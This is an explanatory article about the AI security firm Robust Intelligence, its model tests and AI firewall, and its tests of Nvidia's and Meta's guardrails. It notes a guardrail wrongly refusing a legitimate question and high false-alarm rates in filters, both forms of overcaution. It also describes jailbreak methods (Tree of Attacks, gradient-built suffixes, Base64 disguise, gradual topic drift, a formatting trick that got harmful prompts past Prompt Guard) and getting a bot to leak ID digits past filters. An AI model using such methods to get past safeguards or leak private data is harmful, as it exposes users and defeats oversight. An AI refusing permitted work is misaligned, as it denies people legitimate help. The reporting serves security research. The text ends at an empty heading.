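# Robust Intelligence and Amin Karbasi: an AI validation and security company

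## Who founded Robust Intelligence, and what Amin Karbasi did there

Robust Intelligence was a San Francisco company that tested AI models for faults and sold software to protect models in use. Its best-known product was the "AI firewall", a program that checks each input to a model, and in later versions each output, and can flag or block it. Yaron Singer, a Harvard computer science professor, and his former student Kojin Oshiba founded the company in 2019. Cisco, a networking equipment maker, bought it in 2024. Amin Karbasi, a machine learning researcher from Yale and Google, seems to have joined more than four years after the founding. He was chief scientist before the sale and now leads an AI research group at Cisco.

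### The founders

Robust Intelligence listed Singer and Oshiba as its founders on its website, and repeated both names and the year in its guide for job applicants. Harvard Magazine's *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities* lists the same two founders, but its author, Olivia Farrar, worked at the company in 2021 and 2022, so the article isn't a fully independent source.

Some business databases list four founders. Seedtable's *Robust Intelligence*, for example, adds Alexander Rilee and Eric Balkanski to Singer and Oshiba. Columbia Engineering's faculty profile *Eric Balkanski* also credits Balkanski with co-founding the company. He took his doctorate at Harvard under Singer, so an early role is quite plausible. The claim for Rilee seems to rest on the databases alone. "Co-founder" is a loose title, and a start-up can leave an early collaborator off its website without being dishonest. Singer and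 Oshiba are the safe answer, with Balkanski as a probable early participant. Karbasi does not appear on either the two-founder or the four-founder list.

Most of the detail about the early years comes from *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, a profile by Lacy Warner that the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published on its own site. Sequoia was the company's first investor and had a stake in the success the profile describes, so the profile's dates and headcounts are more reliable than its judgments.

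According to Warner, Oshiba was an undergraduate who got special permission to take Singer's graduate seminar and sat in the front row. The two began writing papers together. When Singer later proposed a company, Oshiba agreed before asking what it would do. Oshiba said in an interview, Help Net Security's *AI security 2024*, that the research showed AI systems are extremely sensitive to small changes in data. Singer took leave from Harvard to run the company. Harvard's *Prof. Yaron Singer* lists him on the faculty from 2013 to 2022.

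### Predictions treated as facts

The company's first products were for predictive models, which output a score, a class or a number, such as the chance that a customer will book a room or that an email is spam. A second program, the decision algorithm, usually uses this output to choose an action.

Singer ran into trouble with this arrangement as a graduate student at Berkeley, when he started a company called Bidwave to work out who was influential on social media. The system kept giving wrong answers, and he couldn't prove mathematically that his approach should work. He came to think the problem was in how the two programs were connected. He gave his usual example, a navigation app such as Google Maps, in *How To Make AI Safer & More Reliable* (2023), an episode of the podcast What's Your Problem. A machine learning model first predicts how long each stretch of road will take. An algorithm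 then finds the fastest route, treating those predictions as if they were measured times. When asked whether people should trust the directions less because of this, Singer said yes, at least from a mathematical point of view.

The errors don't cancel out as they would in an average, because the algorithm picks the route with the lowest estimated time, which favours routes the model has underestimated. Suppose one route across town takes 30 minutes and nine others take 35, and the model's estimate for each is off by up to six minutes either way, independently and with every error in that range equally likely. The estimates are off by only three minutes on average, but with nine slower routes, there is a good chance that the model has badly underestimated at least one. The driver ends up on a slower road about 48 percent of the time.

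Singer's more expensive example was Zillow, the American property company, which used a model's price estimates to buy houses and then shut that business after heavy losses. He blamed "distributional drift", a change in the data, because the model had learned from sales before the Covid-19 pandemic and was pricing houses during it. In an early-2022 interview, Calcalist's *The man who's restoring common logic to artificial intelligence*, he said that his firewall could have caught the problem in advance. As far as the podcast's host knew, Zillow was not a customer, so this is an untested claim from someone selling the product.

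The failures that Singer described at actual customers were more mundane. Someone enters a year of birth in the field for age, and an insurer's model treats the applicant as 1,985 years old. A price is entered in yen and the model treats it as dollars. Robust Intelligence also wrote about fraud-detection models whose results changed entirely when one letter in the input was capitalized. These are real problems that a program can check for, but they are not really the problem from Singer's research. Bad data can ruin the output of an excellent model, whereas the navigation example goes wrong with clean data and a model that is only slightly inaccurate. If there are mathematical limits on decisions made from predictions, filtering the inputs does not remove them. The research therefore gave the founders good reason to distrust model outputs, but much less reason to think a firewall would correct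 them.

### The first customer and the money

Near the end of 2019, Singer built a pilot to show JPMorgan Chase the weaknesses in its predictive models. The bank turned him down after one of its engineers decided it didn't need such a product. Bill Coughran, a Sequoia partner and former Google engineering executive, invested and introduced Singer to JPMorgan's head of AI and quantum security, who said in February 2020, a month before the pandemic arrived, that there would be a budget in six months.

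Robust Intelligence made its first sale in September 2020, to the travel company Expedia, after a cold message on LinkedIn. Expedia's vice president of data science cared more about quality control than security. He had many researchers with doctorates who were weaker as programmers, and he wanted help finding faults in what they built. Robust Intelligence showed him a mock-up made in the design program Figma to look like working software. Warner writes that Expedia went ahead despite how new the product was, so Expedia evidently knew it was buying something early, though perhaps not how early. "Now we have to make this work," Oshiba remembers thinking. The founders hoped contract negotiations would go slowly, to give the engineers more time.

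Three months before the delivery date, seven of the twelve staff quit, discouraged that a year and a half of work had produced one customer. Singer and Oshiba considered giving the investors their money back, but chose to carry on. The remaining five people delivered to Expedia on time. JPMorgan Chase came back, and Deloitte, Intuit and the US government followed.

StartupIntros (2020) dates the announcement of Robust Intelligence's first $14 million to October 21, 2020 and lists it as a single seed round, but Global Venturing describes it as two rounds added together. Calcalist's *The Israeli Harvard professor who raised $30 million from Tiger Global* (2021) splits it into $3 million before the pandemic and $11 million in March 2020, with Sequoia leading both rounds. If those dates are right, investors had put in the whole $14 million six months before the company sold anything. In December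 2021 the company raised another $30 million, bringing the total to $44 million. The investment firm Tiger Global led that round, and Sequoia and two other early backers, Harpoon and Engineering Capital, joined it, as SiliconANGLE's *Tiger Global leads $30M round for AI reliability startup Robust Intelligence* (2021) reported. Seedtable and StartupIntros list higher totals, $47 million and $58 million, which may reflect smaller investments that the company did not announce as rounds.

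The product's sales are much harder to establish. According to Warner, the company had one customer after a year and a half, which would be early 2021 if counted from the summer of 2019. Yet Global Venturing, in its report on the $14 million, said the company had ten clients and fifteen staff. Unpaid trials might explain the difference. By December 2021, Calcalist was reporting dozens of clients, including PayPal and Expedia, and about fifty employees. In the early 2022 interview, the newspaper put sales of the firewall at tens of millions of dollars.

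That last figure deserves little weight, because Calcalist stated it as fact, with no accounts to support it, in an admiring profile of the chief executive. Even $20 million spread over three dozen customers comes to more than half a million dollars each, within about a year of the company having one customer and five employees. Warner also describes a seven-figure, multi-year contract that Singer hoped to sign in January 2023 as one of the company's biggest. Both accounts could just about be true if "sales" meant the full value of long contracts and nearly every customer signed a large one, but it seems likelier that the figure was imprecise. Sequoia's version has its own slant, since nearly failing makes a better founder's story, but an investor has no obvious motive to understate early revenue.

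### The turn to generative models

In January 2023, while Singer and his staff were on a company trip to Las Vegas, a prospective contract with a large consulting firm ran into trouble. The firm's chief executive had just returned from the World Economic Forum in Davos, where everyone was talking about large language models, and now doubted that Robust Intelligence's products were still relevant. ChatGPT was about two months old. Other customers also paused their spending because they no longer wanted to buy products for older kinds of AI and didn't yet know what they would build with large language models.

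Generative models, such as the language models behind chatbots, produce text or images. Predictive models mostly receive rows of data in a fixed format, so a simple check can confirm, for example, that an age lies between 0 and 120. Checks like that don't help with a chatbot, because users can type anything and its answer can be almost anything.

It also allows attacks in plain language. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model ignore its safety rules, such as a rule against writing fraudulent emails. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an outsider's instructions instead of its developer's. The user may type this text, or it may be in a web page or document that the model reads for an innocent user. The terms overlap in practice. In 2023, Singer described prompt injection as writing prompts that draw undesirable responses from a model, which would include jailbreaks.

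On *What's Your Problem*, Singer split the new risk into likelihood and impact. Likelihood had gone up because hundreds of millions of people were now experimenting with the same few models. Impact was going up because companies had begun to let language models write programs and query databases, and would soon let them place orders. The point about impact repeats the old navigation argument, in which a model's output leads directly to an action without anyone checking it first.

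Singer responded by putting Oshiba in charge of two engineers, who were to build a working firewall for generative models within six weeks and put out a new release every six weeks after that. Warner describes the plan but does not say whether the first prototype met its deadline. Within six months the whole company was working on guardrails, the rules or filters that limit a language model's inputs and outputs. The first paying customer for the new product was a Fortune 100 company that Singer met at a Cisco conference.

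### Amin Karbasi

Karbasi came from academic machine learning. He earned his doctorate at EPFL in Switzerland, became a professor at Yale and also worked as a staff scientist at Google. According to Cisco's *Amin Karbasi*, his work at Google covered training-data selection, privacy and making optimisation practical at large scale for foundation models (big general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots). The *Amin Karbasi* page on his own site lists his post at Robust Intelligence as chief scientist, while Cisco's page lists it as "Chief Science Officer". Neither page calls him a founder, nor does Stanford's *Amin Karbasi*.

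All three biographies leave out when he joined, and no reliable public source seems to give the date, but his listed affiliations narrow it down. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), a paper by company staff and Yale researchers, presented a form of algorithmic red teaming, in which software generates many hostile test prompts and judges the model's answers. It lists Singer under Robust Intelligence and Karbasi under Yale University and Google Research. When the company later promoted the paper in an interview with the two men, Robust Intelligence's *AI Security Interview Series*, it introduced Karbasi as an associate professor at Yale, which suggests he was not yet its chief scientist. A speaker listing for a 2024 event, Vector Institute's *Amin Karbasi*, still had him at Yale and Google, but it is unreliable because the biography below his name belongs to somebody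 else. In September 2024, *Extracting Memorized Training Data via Decomposition* (Su, Vellore and colleagues, 2024) listed him with the company.

So he probably joined between December 2023 and the late summer of 2024. Cisco bought the company that August, so he was probably chief scientist of an independent Robust Intelligence for less than a year. Affiliations on papers can lag behind job changes, and he may have advised the company informally before taking the post. But on this evidence, the firewall, the Expedia contract and the turn to generative models all came before he joined, and his known contribution in those years was as an outside research collaborator.

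Karbasi's larger role came after the sale. Cisco launched a research group called Foundation AI in 2025 with Singer at its head, and Karbasi now leads it. Techzine's *Cisco launches Foundation AI and introduces open-source security AI model* (2025) described the group as a continuation of what Robust Intelligence had set out to do. Karbasi's site gives his title as vice president and chief AI scientist, while his Cisco and Stanford profiles list him as a senior director, presumably from before a promotion. He is also an adjunct professor of management science and engineering at Stanford.

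Karbasi does not appear to have said publicly what Robust Intelligence was for. The well-known statements are Singer's, including the mission to "eliminate AI risk", which Singer conceded the company would be striving towards forever. Karbasi's publications since then concern Cisco's work. *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026), released on December 2, 2026, presents 1,294 tasks for measuring whether AI agents, meaning models that choose and operate tools by themselves, can break into computer systems, investigate intrusions and repair flaws. The announcement includes an endorsement from Ashish Goel, who chairs the Stanford department where Karbasi is an adjunct. Goel argues that someone other than the model developers should maintain such tests, and that Cisco is well placed to do it.

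## How the model tests and the AI firewall worked

The tests that Robust Intelligence sold also set up its firewall, because the software used their results to write the firewall's rules.

Model validation means testing a model for failures before and during its use. Most developers already do a simple version, keeping some of their data out of training and measuring the model's accuracy on it. According to Robust Intelligence's *Product Overview*, a page from the manual for its early software, this test falls short because the held-out data is clean, while the data a model receives in use often isn't. Other teams change the systems that supply the model's data, and the world changes too. These changes may not cause an error message, so the model can get worse without anyone noticing.

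### A stress test, step by step

The company called the tests it ran before deployment "stress testing". A customer supplied a reference dataset of clean training data, an evaluation dataset of rows that the model had not trained on but that resembled those it would receive in use, and, ideally, the model itself. Customers could add labels (the correct answers) so that the software could measure accuracy as well as changes in the model's output.

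The software treated the model as a black box. Robust Intelligence asked only for a short file with a function that takes an input and returns a prediction. The tests were therefore easy to run on almost any predictive model, but a test could find an input that broke the model without revealing what was wrong inside it.

The software first used the reference dataset to determine what normal rows look like, including the range of each numeric column, the categories in each categorical column and which columns are never empty. It checked the evaluation dataset against those rules. Then it altered some rows, ran them through the model and compared the new predictions with the original ones. Each test ended in a pass, a warning, a failure or a skip, with a severity from none to high.

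A customer who didn't want to connect the model could submit its past predictions, and the software would estimate most of the results statistically. Without the model or its predictions, the software could only check the data.

All of this depends on the reference dataset being clean. If the age column of the training data already contains a birth year such as 1985, a rule based on the highest and lowest values will accept 1985 as an age. A separate test for outliers partly guards against this by ignoring rare extremes. In the company's example, the ages 103 and 114 each appear once and every other age is 97 or below, so the test sets its upper limit at 97. It will then also flag a customer who really is 98.

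### What the tests looked for

Drift tests compare the two datasets to see whether the data has changed. One measure, the population stability index, is the sum of (p − q) × ln(p/q) over all categories, where p is a category's share of the reference data and q is its share of the evaluation data. It is zero when the shares match. In an example from Robust Intelligence's *Tests*, a catalogue of individual checks, a column has two possible values, which appear in 100 and 200 rows of the reference data and in 25 and 150 rows of the evaluation data. The first value's share falls from 33 to 14 percent. The index is about 0.2, and the test fails if the customer has set the limit at 0.1.

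Tests for abnormal inputs count the rows that break a rule, such as those with an age outside 0 to 121 or a country code typed as "uSa", then compare the model's accuracy on those rows with its accuracy on the rest. That comparison can mislead because the two groups may differ in other ways. People who leave their age blank, for example, might be harder to predict anyway. The transformation tests avoid this problem by putting the bad value into a clean row and changing nothing else. For models that read text, Robust Intelligence's *Model Tests* lists similar changes, including typing errors, misspellings and synonyms, which the software usually applied to 5 percent of the words.

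Subset tests split the data by the values in a column and check whether the model does worse on any group than it does overall. Many of the bias tests do something similar for characteristics such as gender and race. Demographic parity compares how often each group gets a positive prediction. By default, each group's rate had to be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate, so a model that approved 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women would fail, because the women's rate is only 70 percent of the men's. Equal opportunity compares how often the model misses people in each group who should have had a positive prediction. If the groups differ in the share of people who qualify, a model can pass one test and fail the other, so the customer has to decide which definition of fairness to use.

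For each row in a sample, the attack tests try different values for a column, such as age, and keep the one that pushes the prediction furthest from the correct answer. A stricter version allows only small changes, such as 12 years on a scale from 0 to 120. In a sample result from Robust Intelligence, changing the column for a user's device moved a model's predictions by an average of 0.0056 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model passed because this was below the warning threshold of 0.01. But the sample had only ten rows, so the pass mostly shows that a short search found no serious problem.

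### The severity score and a worked example

Hundreds of tests will produce some failures by chance. Some of the drift tests, for example, calculate the probability of a difference as large as the one observed if nothing had changed, and fail the data when that probability is below 5 percent. Such a test fails about one time in twenty on data that hasn't changed.

The company used a severity score to separate the failures that mattered from the rest. The score combined how much a failure affected the model's performance with how common it was. It included the effect on performance because, as Singer explained on What's Your Problem, a column may be full of errors that do no harm if the model doesn't use it.

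In a hypothetical example, a model is right 90 percent of the time on normal rows, but only 55 percent of the time on the 1 percent of rows where someone has entered a birth year instead of an age. Overall accuracy is 0.99 × 90 + 0.01 × 55, or 89.65 percent, a fall of 0.35 points. In an evaluation dataset of 10,000 rows, chance typically moves measured accuracy by about 0.3 points, so a developer watching the average would have no reason to worry.

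A test for impossible ages separates the 100 faulty rows from the other 9,900 and finds a 35-point gap in accuracy. Accuracy on 100 rows typically varies by about 5 points by chance, so this is clearly a real fault. For the people in those rows, the risk of a wrong prediction has risen from 10 to 45 percent.

*Product Overview* names the two parts of the score but gives no formula for combining them. If the software multiplied them, 35 points times 1 percent would be 0.35 points, and the fault would look as small as it did in the average. A customer would do better to read the two numbers separately.

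There is little public evidence that these tests helped real customers. Singer said on the podcast that a stress test for a real estate company (not Zillow, he added) had found drift and messy data that were distorting its model's results. He didn't name the company or give figures. The case is believable, since such faults are common and the tests are well suited to finding them, but it doesn't show how often the tests found problems the customer's own staff would have missed.

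### Continuous testing

Continuous testing meant running the same kind of tests on a schedule once the model was in use. The customer logged the model's inputs and predictions, and the software read each new batch, compared it with the reference data and sent alerts. In *Eliminate AI failures*, a Practical AI interview recorded in late 2021, Singer said that "the best integration is no integration". Software that only reads logs can't slow down or crash a model, but it also can't stop a bad prediction, because the model has already made it.

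Often nobody knows the correct answers at this stage. A lender, for example, may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. One workaround in the company's catalogue estimates accuracy from the model's confidence in its predictions. Suppose the model was wrong on 10 percent of the reference rows. The software finds the confidence level that 10 percent of those rows fall below. If 18 percent of new rows fall below the same level, it estimates that accuracy has dropped to 82 percent.

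This works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If a model has learned that older people are more likely to go to hospital, it might be extremely confident in its prediction for a customer whose age is recorded as 1,985. The confidence estimate would miss the error, but a simple range check would catch it.

### The first AI firewall

The first AI firewall applied such checks before the model made its prediction. The software turned the results of a stress test into a file of rules, and the customer added a line of code that put the firewall between the incoming data and the model. For each row of data, the firewall could let it pass, flag it, block it or "impute" a value, replacing the suspicious entry with a more likely one. Robust Intelligence's *Protecting Your Model with AI Firewall* demonstrates the process with a fraud-detection model. When the user changes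 one count in a transaction to 100,000, the firewall flags the row.

By default, the firewall flagged problem rows and blocked only those that seemed likely to cause an error in the software. Customers could choose a stricter setting. The default was sensible because unusual values are often correct.

Filling in values is riskier. In Singer's birth-year example, the firewall could replace 1985 with the most common age in the data. The prediction would then look reasonable, but it would be based on a typical customer's age instead of the applicant's. A clerk who saw 1985 in the age field would guess that it was a birth year and work out the age. For a decision as important as health insurance, it would be safer to block the row and ask for the correct age.

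On *Practical AI*, Singer argued against training the model itself to cope with bad inputs because this lowers its accuracy too much. He said that making an image classifier reasonably resistant to hostile inputs would reduce its accuracy from 98 percent to 37, and called this "a mathematical fact". He didn't name the study, and a result for image classifiers doesn't establish what would happen to an insurer's model, which uses a table of ages and prices. He argued more convincingly that a separate filter makes engineering sense, because programmers don't normally write their own antivirus software and a company can update the filter without retraining the model.

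But a separate filter still has to recognise a bad input. An age of 1985 is easy to recognise as an error, but it is much harder to detect a fraudster's input when all the values look ordinary. Hostile inputs of that sort were part of the reason for wanting a firewall.

### Testing language models

For generative models, the company built a newer testing product, which Robust Intelligence's *Identify model vulnerabilities with AI Validation* describes. It used algorithmic red teaming, with thousands of prompts and another AI system to judge the answers. The tests covered more than 150 categories of security and safety problems in four groups:

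- Abuse failures include hate speech, disinformation and malicious code.
- Privacy failures include leaks of personal data or of information about the model.
- Integrity failures are answers that are false, off the topic or against the customer's policy.
- Availability failures happen when someone overloads the model or runs up its computing costs.

Some of these need no attacker. A chatbot can invent a refund policy for a perfectly honest customer.

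Some of the hostile prompts were simple disguises, such as a forbidden request written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. Others came from searches. In Tree of Attacks, the method from the paper Karbasi co-wrote before joining the company, one language model writes several versions of an attack, drops those that are off topic, tries the rest on the target, and improves the ones that came closest to working. Another search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, adds a string of odd-looking text to a request and changes it piece by piece until the model complies. It needs access to a model's internal calculations, so a tester who can only send prompts has to build the string on a different model, and it may not work on the target.

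After the tests, the customer received a report that matched the results to industry and regulatory standards and recommended filter rules. A sample screen on the company's site showed a model with weaknesses involving violence, sensitive information, malicious code and the extraction of its hidden instructions. The recommended rules included filters for prompt injection, personal data and toxic language.

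The judging is less certain than it was for predictive models, where the software could check each prediction against a label. Here, one AI system judges another's answers. If the judge were wrong about 2 percent of 5,000 answers, the report would contain 100 mistaken verdicts, and the company's description gives no error rate for the judge. A clean report is also evidence only about the attacks the software tried. The company kept adding new attacks and could rerun the tests on models already in use, but this helps only with attacks that somebody has discovered.

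### The second AI firewall

The second AI firewall used filters of this kind to screen a chatbot's conversations as they happened. Datadog, whose software monitors computer systems, describes the checks in its guide *Robust Intelligence AI Firewall*. The firewall checked incoming messages for prompt injection, personal data and attempts to extract the model's hidden instructions. It also checked the chatbot's answers for false information, sensitive data and harmful content, and blocked those that broke the customer's standards.

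False information is probably the hardest item on that list to detect. A filter can look for the format of a credit card number, but it can't recognise a false statement without something to compare it with. If a chatbot answers from a company's own documents, the filter can check the answer against them, but for open-ended questions there may be no such source.

The name "firewall" suggests more certainty than the product could offer. A basic network firewall applies fixed rules based on where traffic comes from and where it is going. An AI firewall is more like a web application firewall, which checks the requests people send to a website for attacks. Robust Intelligence's *Protect your AI applications with AI Firewall* advertised plugins that connected its product to web application firewalls. But an AI firewall's results are estimates, because it has to interpret the meaning of text and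 an attacker can word the same request in many ways.

The firewall also differs from safety training, which teaches the model itself to refuse harmful requests. A bank that rents a chatbot from another company usually can't do much to retrain it, but can put a filter in front of it. Using both is better than using one, although a prompt that gets past the model's training may also get past the filter. Unlike continuous testing, which monitors the model after the fact, a firewall has to check an answer before it reaches the user, which can add a delay.

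### How many attacks, and how many false alarms

Hostile prompts are usually a small share of the total, so even a good filter produces many false alarms. In another example with invented numbers, 1,000 out of 1,000,000 prompts are hostile. The filter catches 95 percent of them and wrongly stops 1 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile prompts | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
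| Harmless prompts | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All prompts | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

About 9 percent of the prompts the filter stops are hostile. Security staff who reviewed them would read more than ten harmless prompts for every attack. For half of the stopped prompts to be hostile, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to just under 0.1 percent.

The 50 attacks that get through may matter more, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting past the filter at least once in 14 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, so an attacker who learns from each refusal could do better, and one who keeps repeating a trick the filter recognises would do worse.

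Whether this many false alarms is acceptable depends on what the chatbot can do. Refusing 9,990 harmless questions is probably worse than letting through a few rude answers if the chatbot suggests recipes, but it may be acceptable if the chatbot can issue refunds.

A buyer would therefore want to know the firewall's catch rate, its false-alarm rate and the delay it adds. Robust Intelligence advertised "low latency" and "the greatest performance of any guardrail offering", but its product page gives no figures for these, and none seem to be public. The company may have shown measurements to customers privately. Without public figures, outsiders can't tell whether the product was better or worse than the imaginary filter in the table.

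Singer described the firewall more cautiously in an interview than the company did on its product page. In August 2023, the host of *What's Your Problem* asked him how it could protect against attacks nobody had found yet. Singer began by recommending that companies test a model exhaustively before using it, and then restrict it to the smallest task that meets their needs. Restricting the model doesn't depend on a filter's accuracy, since a chatbot with no access to customer records can't leak them.

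## What the company found in Nvidia's and Meta's safeguards

Robust Intelligence seems to have published no measurements of its own firewall, but it published tests of free guardrail software from two much larger companies. It tested Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails in 2023 and Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M in 2024, and found faults in both. The tests were small, though, and newspapers and lawyers who repeated one result blamed Nvidia for a filter Nvidia didn't write.

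### The jobs-report bot

Nvidia, the chipmaker, released NeMo Guardrails in April 2023. Developers use it to write rules, which Nvidia calls rails, for what a chatbot may discuss and how it should answer. Jonathan Cohen, Nvidia's vice-president of applied research, announced it in *Right on Track*, promising "all the code, examples and documentation businesses need to add safety". The project's documentation, however, described the examples as demonstrations of how to build rails, not "out-of-the-box safety features", and strongly recommended strengthening them before real use.

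About a month later, Robust Intelligence tested version 0.1.0, the first release. The company's two-part *NeMo Guardrails Early Look* (2023) begins with one of Nvidia's own examples, a bot with rules to answer questions about a US government jobs report and politely decline everything else. An OpenAI model wrote the bot's answers.

The rules generally blocked simple attempts to change the subject. In longer conversations, however, the researchers got the bot to discuss the *Back to the Future* films, a former US president and the Franco-Prussian War. Once it had gone off topic, they could lead it further away. It also behaved very differently after each restart, and by the end of one chat it was refusing a legitimate question about the jobs report.

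The researchers concluded that simple prompts could eventually give a user "unfettered access" to the underlying model. Their observations don't quite support this, because the bot would answer only factual questions even when it went off topic. Off-topic answers like the jobs bot's explanation of *Back to the Future* are embarrassing but not dangerous. The test showed that the rules could fail, but not how often, because the researchers didn't report how many conversations they tried or how many went wrong. They also couldn't tell whether the inconsistency came from the rules, the model or both.

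### A phone plan that didn't exist

For the second part, Robust Intelligence invented a phone company with 50 plans and asked the bot to recommend one. When the researchers supplied the plans as a table, the bot gave details that weren't in it. They attributed this to the model's trouble with tables and rewrote the plans as sentences. They then adapted Nvidia's fact-checking rule, which uses a language model to check whether an answer agrees with the data.

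The bot answered the first three questions almost without error. On the fourth, it offered a "plan 55" with 30 gigabytes of data a month for 69.99. No plan in the data had such a large allowance or such a high price. The fact-checking rule did not block the answer.

According to Robust Intelligence, Nvidia explained that language models have difficulty verifying many facts in a single query. That's plausible, but it also suggests that a language model was the wrong tool, since an ordinary database lookup would have shown that there was no such plan. Asking a model to check an answer makes more sense when the answer paraphrases a long document than when it quotes a price from a list of fifty.

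### The personal data

The best-known account of these tests, the Financial Times' *Nvidia's AI software tricked into leaking data* (2023), reported that the researchers had easily broken through the guardrails on Nvidia's system and, in one test, made it release personal information from a database. But Nvidia had supplied no guardrail for personal data, and Robust Intelligence's researchers had written the one that failed.

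The researchers explained in a caveat beside the experiment that they had written the filter, that they were new to the software, and that their work might not represent the best the software could do. The Financial Times and The Decoder's *Researchers claim they hacked Nvidia's NeMo framework* left out this caveat. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz repeated the claim about Nvidia's platform in *AI Software Manipulated into Leaking Sensitive Data*.

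The researchers gave a bot a table of imaginary employees, including a column that stood in for social security numbers. They wrote three filters for the bot's answers. The first checked for the column's name, the second also checked for numbers in the right format, and the third added a language model to judge whether an answer contained such a number. The researchers got past all three by having the bot disguise what it was leaking. Against the second filter, the bot got several digits wrong and mixed in some from another employee's number, but against the third it correctly gave the last four digits.

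This is a problem for any filter on a bot's answers, including the one Robust Intelligence sold. If the bot can read a secret and the user can tell it how to write its answer, the filter has to recognise every way the secret could be disguised. Robust Intelligence expected better models to help attackers, since they would follow attackers' instructions more faithfully. That seems right if the filter stays the same, but a better model can also make a better filter, so it's not obvious whether attackers or defenders gain overall.

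### Nvidia's reply

Cohen told the Financial Times that the software was a "starting point" for building chatbots and that Robust Intelligence had identified further steps developers would need to take before using it in a real product. This reply is consistent with the documentation but hard to reconcile with the launch announcement. He said Nvidia had received no other reports of misbehaviour but declined to say how many businesses used the software, so the lack of complaints means little. Robust Intelligence advised its clients to avoid the product, though its posts called it "an impressive effort" that was moving in the right direction.

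Nvidia told Robust Intelligence that it had fixed one of the root causes, but neither company seems to have said publicly which one. A copy of Nvidia's changelog dates version 0.2.0 to May 31, 2023, the day Robust Intelligence published its first post, and lists changes that made several internal steps, including fact-checking, more repeatable. Those changes would address the complaint about inconsistent behaviour, but the connection is a guess. A month later, in version 0.3.0, Nvidia added tools for measuring how well some of the rules worked, along with first results.

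The software has changed a great deal since the 2023 tests. By mid-2026, Nvidia's *Release Notes* listed version 0.24.1. The library now includes the missing filter for personal data, which Nvidia's *PII Detection* describes, and Nvidia supplies separate models for keeping a bot on topic and for detecting jailbreaks. The 2023 tests do not show how well any of these work.

### Three requirements, and a warning about filters

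Both of Robust Intelligence's posts set out three requirements for a guardrail or firewall. It should give the same correct verdict whenever it is given the same prompt. It should handle the memory of a conversation safely, so that a user can't get around a rule by spreading an attempt over several messages or gradually drifting off topic. It should also give the same verdict on prompts that differ only in wording, not in meaning, which the company called "intent idempotency".

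The three requirements are sensible, and each matches a failure in the tests. The last is much the hardest to meet, because people can express the same meaning in endless ways. However, the company didn't attach numbers to the requirements. Read strictly, they rule out any filter that ever makes a mistake, including the AI firewall, which worked by estimating and was bound to make some. The company did not report in either post how its own product scored on the requirements, and it ended both with an offer to demonstrate the product.

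Before making that offer, Robust Intelligence warned that guardrails and firewalls are "no substitute for appropriate security design". It said developers would do better to remove personal data from whatever the bot can read, or to disconnect the bot from the data altogether. It called putting guardrails around an application like the employee database "a poor use of the technology", and NeMo's developers had discouraged it too.

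A customer who took this advice would have less need for the company's firewall. The firewall would still have some use, because a bot with no access to private records can still insult a user, invent a phone plan or help write a fraudulent email. But the company also advertised that its firewall caught sensitive data in a chatbot's answers. By its own argument, a customer could use that feature to catch accidental leaks but shouldn't rely on it to stop a determined attacker.

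### Prompt-Guard-86M

Meta released Prompt-Guard-86M in July 2024 with its Llama 3.1 language models. This small model labels text as benign, an injection or a jailbreak, and takes little enough compute to run before every request to a chatbot. Aman Priyanshu, a security researcher at Robust Intelligence, tested it within days. He is the only author credited on the version of his post that Cisco later published, and nothing in either version suggests that Karbasi took part.

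Meta had built its filter, Prompt Guard, by further training a Microsoft language model. Priyanshu compared the two and noticed that the extra training had barely changed some of the model's basic components, which suggested a way past the filter. Robust Intelligence's *Bypassing Meta's LLaMA Classifier* (2024) describes a test on 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a public test set. Prompt Guard flagged all 450 prompts, but it flagged only one after a trivial change in formatting that took no skill or computing power. It clearly failed the requirement that a verdict should survive a change of wording.

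The 100 percent score is much less informative. The set contained no harmless prompts, so a program that flagged every prompt would also have scored 100 percent.

Robust Intelligence counted a prompt as detected if Prompt Guard labelled it either an injection or a jailbreak. SC Media's *Meta’s PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say* divides the 450 prompts into 433 injections and 17 jailbreaks, and mentions a plain question about making a weapon that the model labelled an injection. The question is harmful, but it contains no attempt to hijack the chatbot's instructions. The 433 and 17 are probably the model's own labels. If so, it flagged most of the prompts for the wrong reason.

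In its documentation, *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), Meta suggested using only the jailbreak label for messages from users, and both labels for outside material such as web pages. On that reading of the numbers, a developer who followed this advice would have stopped only 17 of the 450 prompts, less than 4 percent, even before anyone changed the formatting. The flaw was real, but the fall from 100 percent probably exaggerates how much protection such a developer lost.

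Even if a hostile prompt gets past the filter, the chatbot behind it may still refuse. SC Media reported that ChatGPT and Claude could both interpret a reformatted hostile prompt but declined to comply. A chatbot with weaker safety training might have complied.

### False alarms

Meta had measured false alarms itself. On English jailbreaks from a source it had not used in training, Prompt Guard caught 97.5 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.9 percent of harmless prompts. On a version of the test in eight languages, it caught 91.5 percent of attacks, with 5.3 percent false alarms. If one prompt in a thousand were hostile, as in the earlier example, only about one in forty of the prompts it flagged would be an attack at the English rates. Meta told developers who found the false alarm rate too high to raise the threshold or retrain the model on their own data. It also warned that attackers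 could design prompts to mislead the filter, and recommended adding other protections. Priyanshu's discovery was therefore an example of a weakness Meta had disclosed, although few readers of the warning would have guessed how little effort it took to exploit.

A harder test gave much worse results. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) compared collections of attacks and ordinary prompts to find words unusually common in attacks, such as "ignore". They had a language model write harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, then checked the sentences by hand. The resulting 339 prompts included questions such as whether it is safe to ignore a warning in code.

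Prompt Guard and the three other open-source injection filters in the study each classified less than 60 percent of the prompts correctly, when random guessing would get 50 percent. They raised false alarms on the rest, more than 40 percent. Li and Liu chose these prompts to be difficult, so the false alarm rate in ordinary use would be much lower, and they were also introducing a competing filter. Still, the result fits the suspicion about the 450 prompts, because a filter that reacts to particular words can score very well on a set of attacks even if it can't tell an attack from an innocent request.

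### What Meta changed

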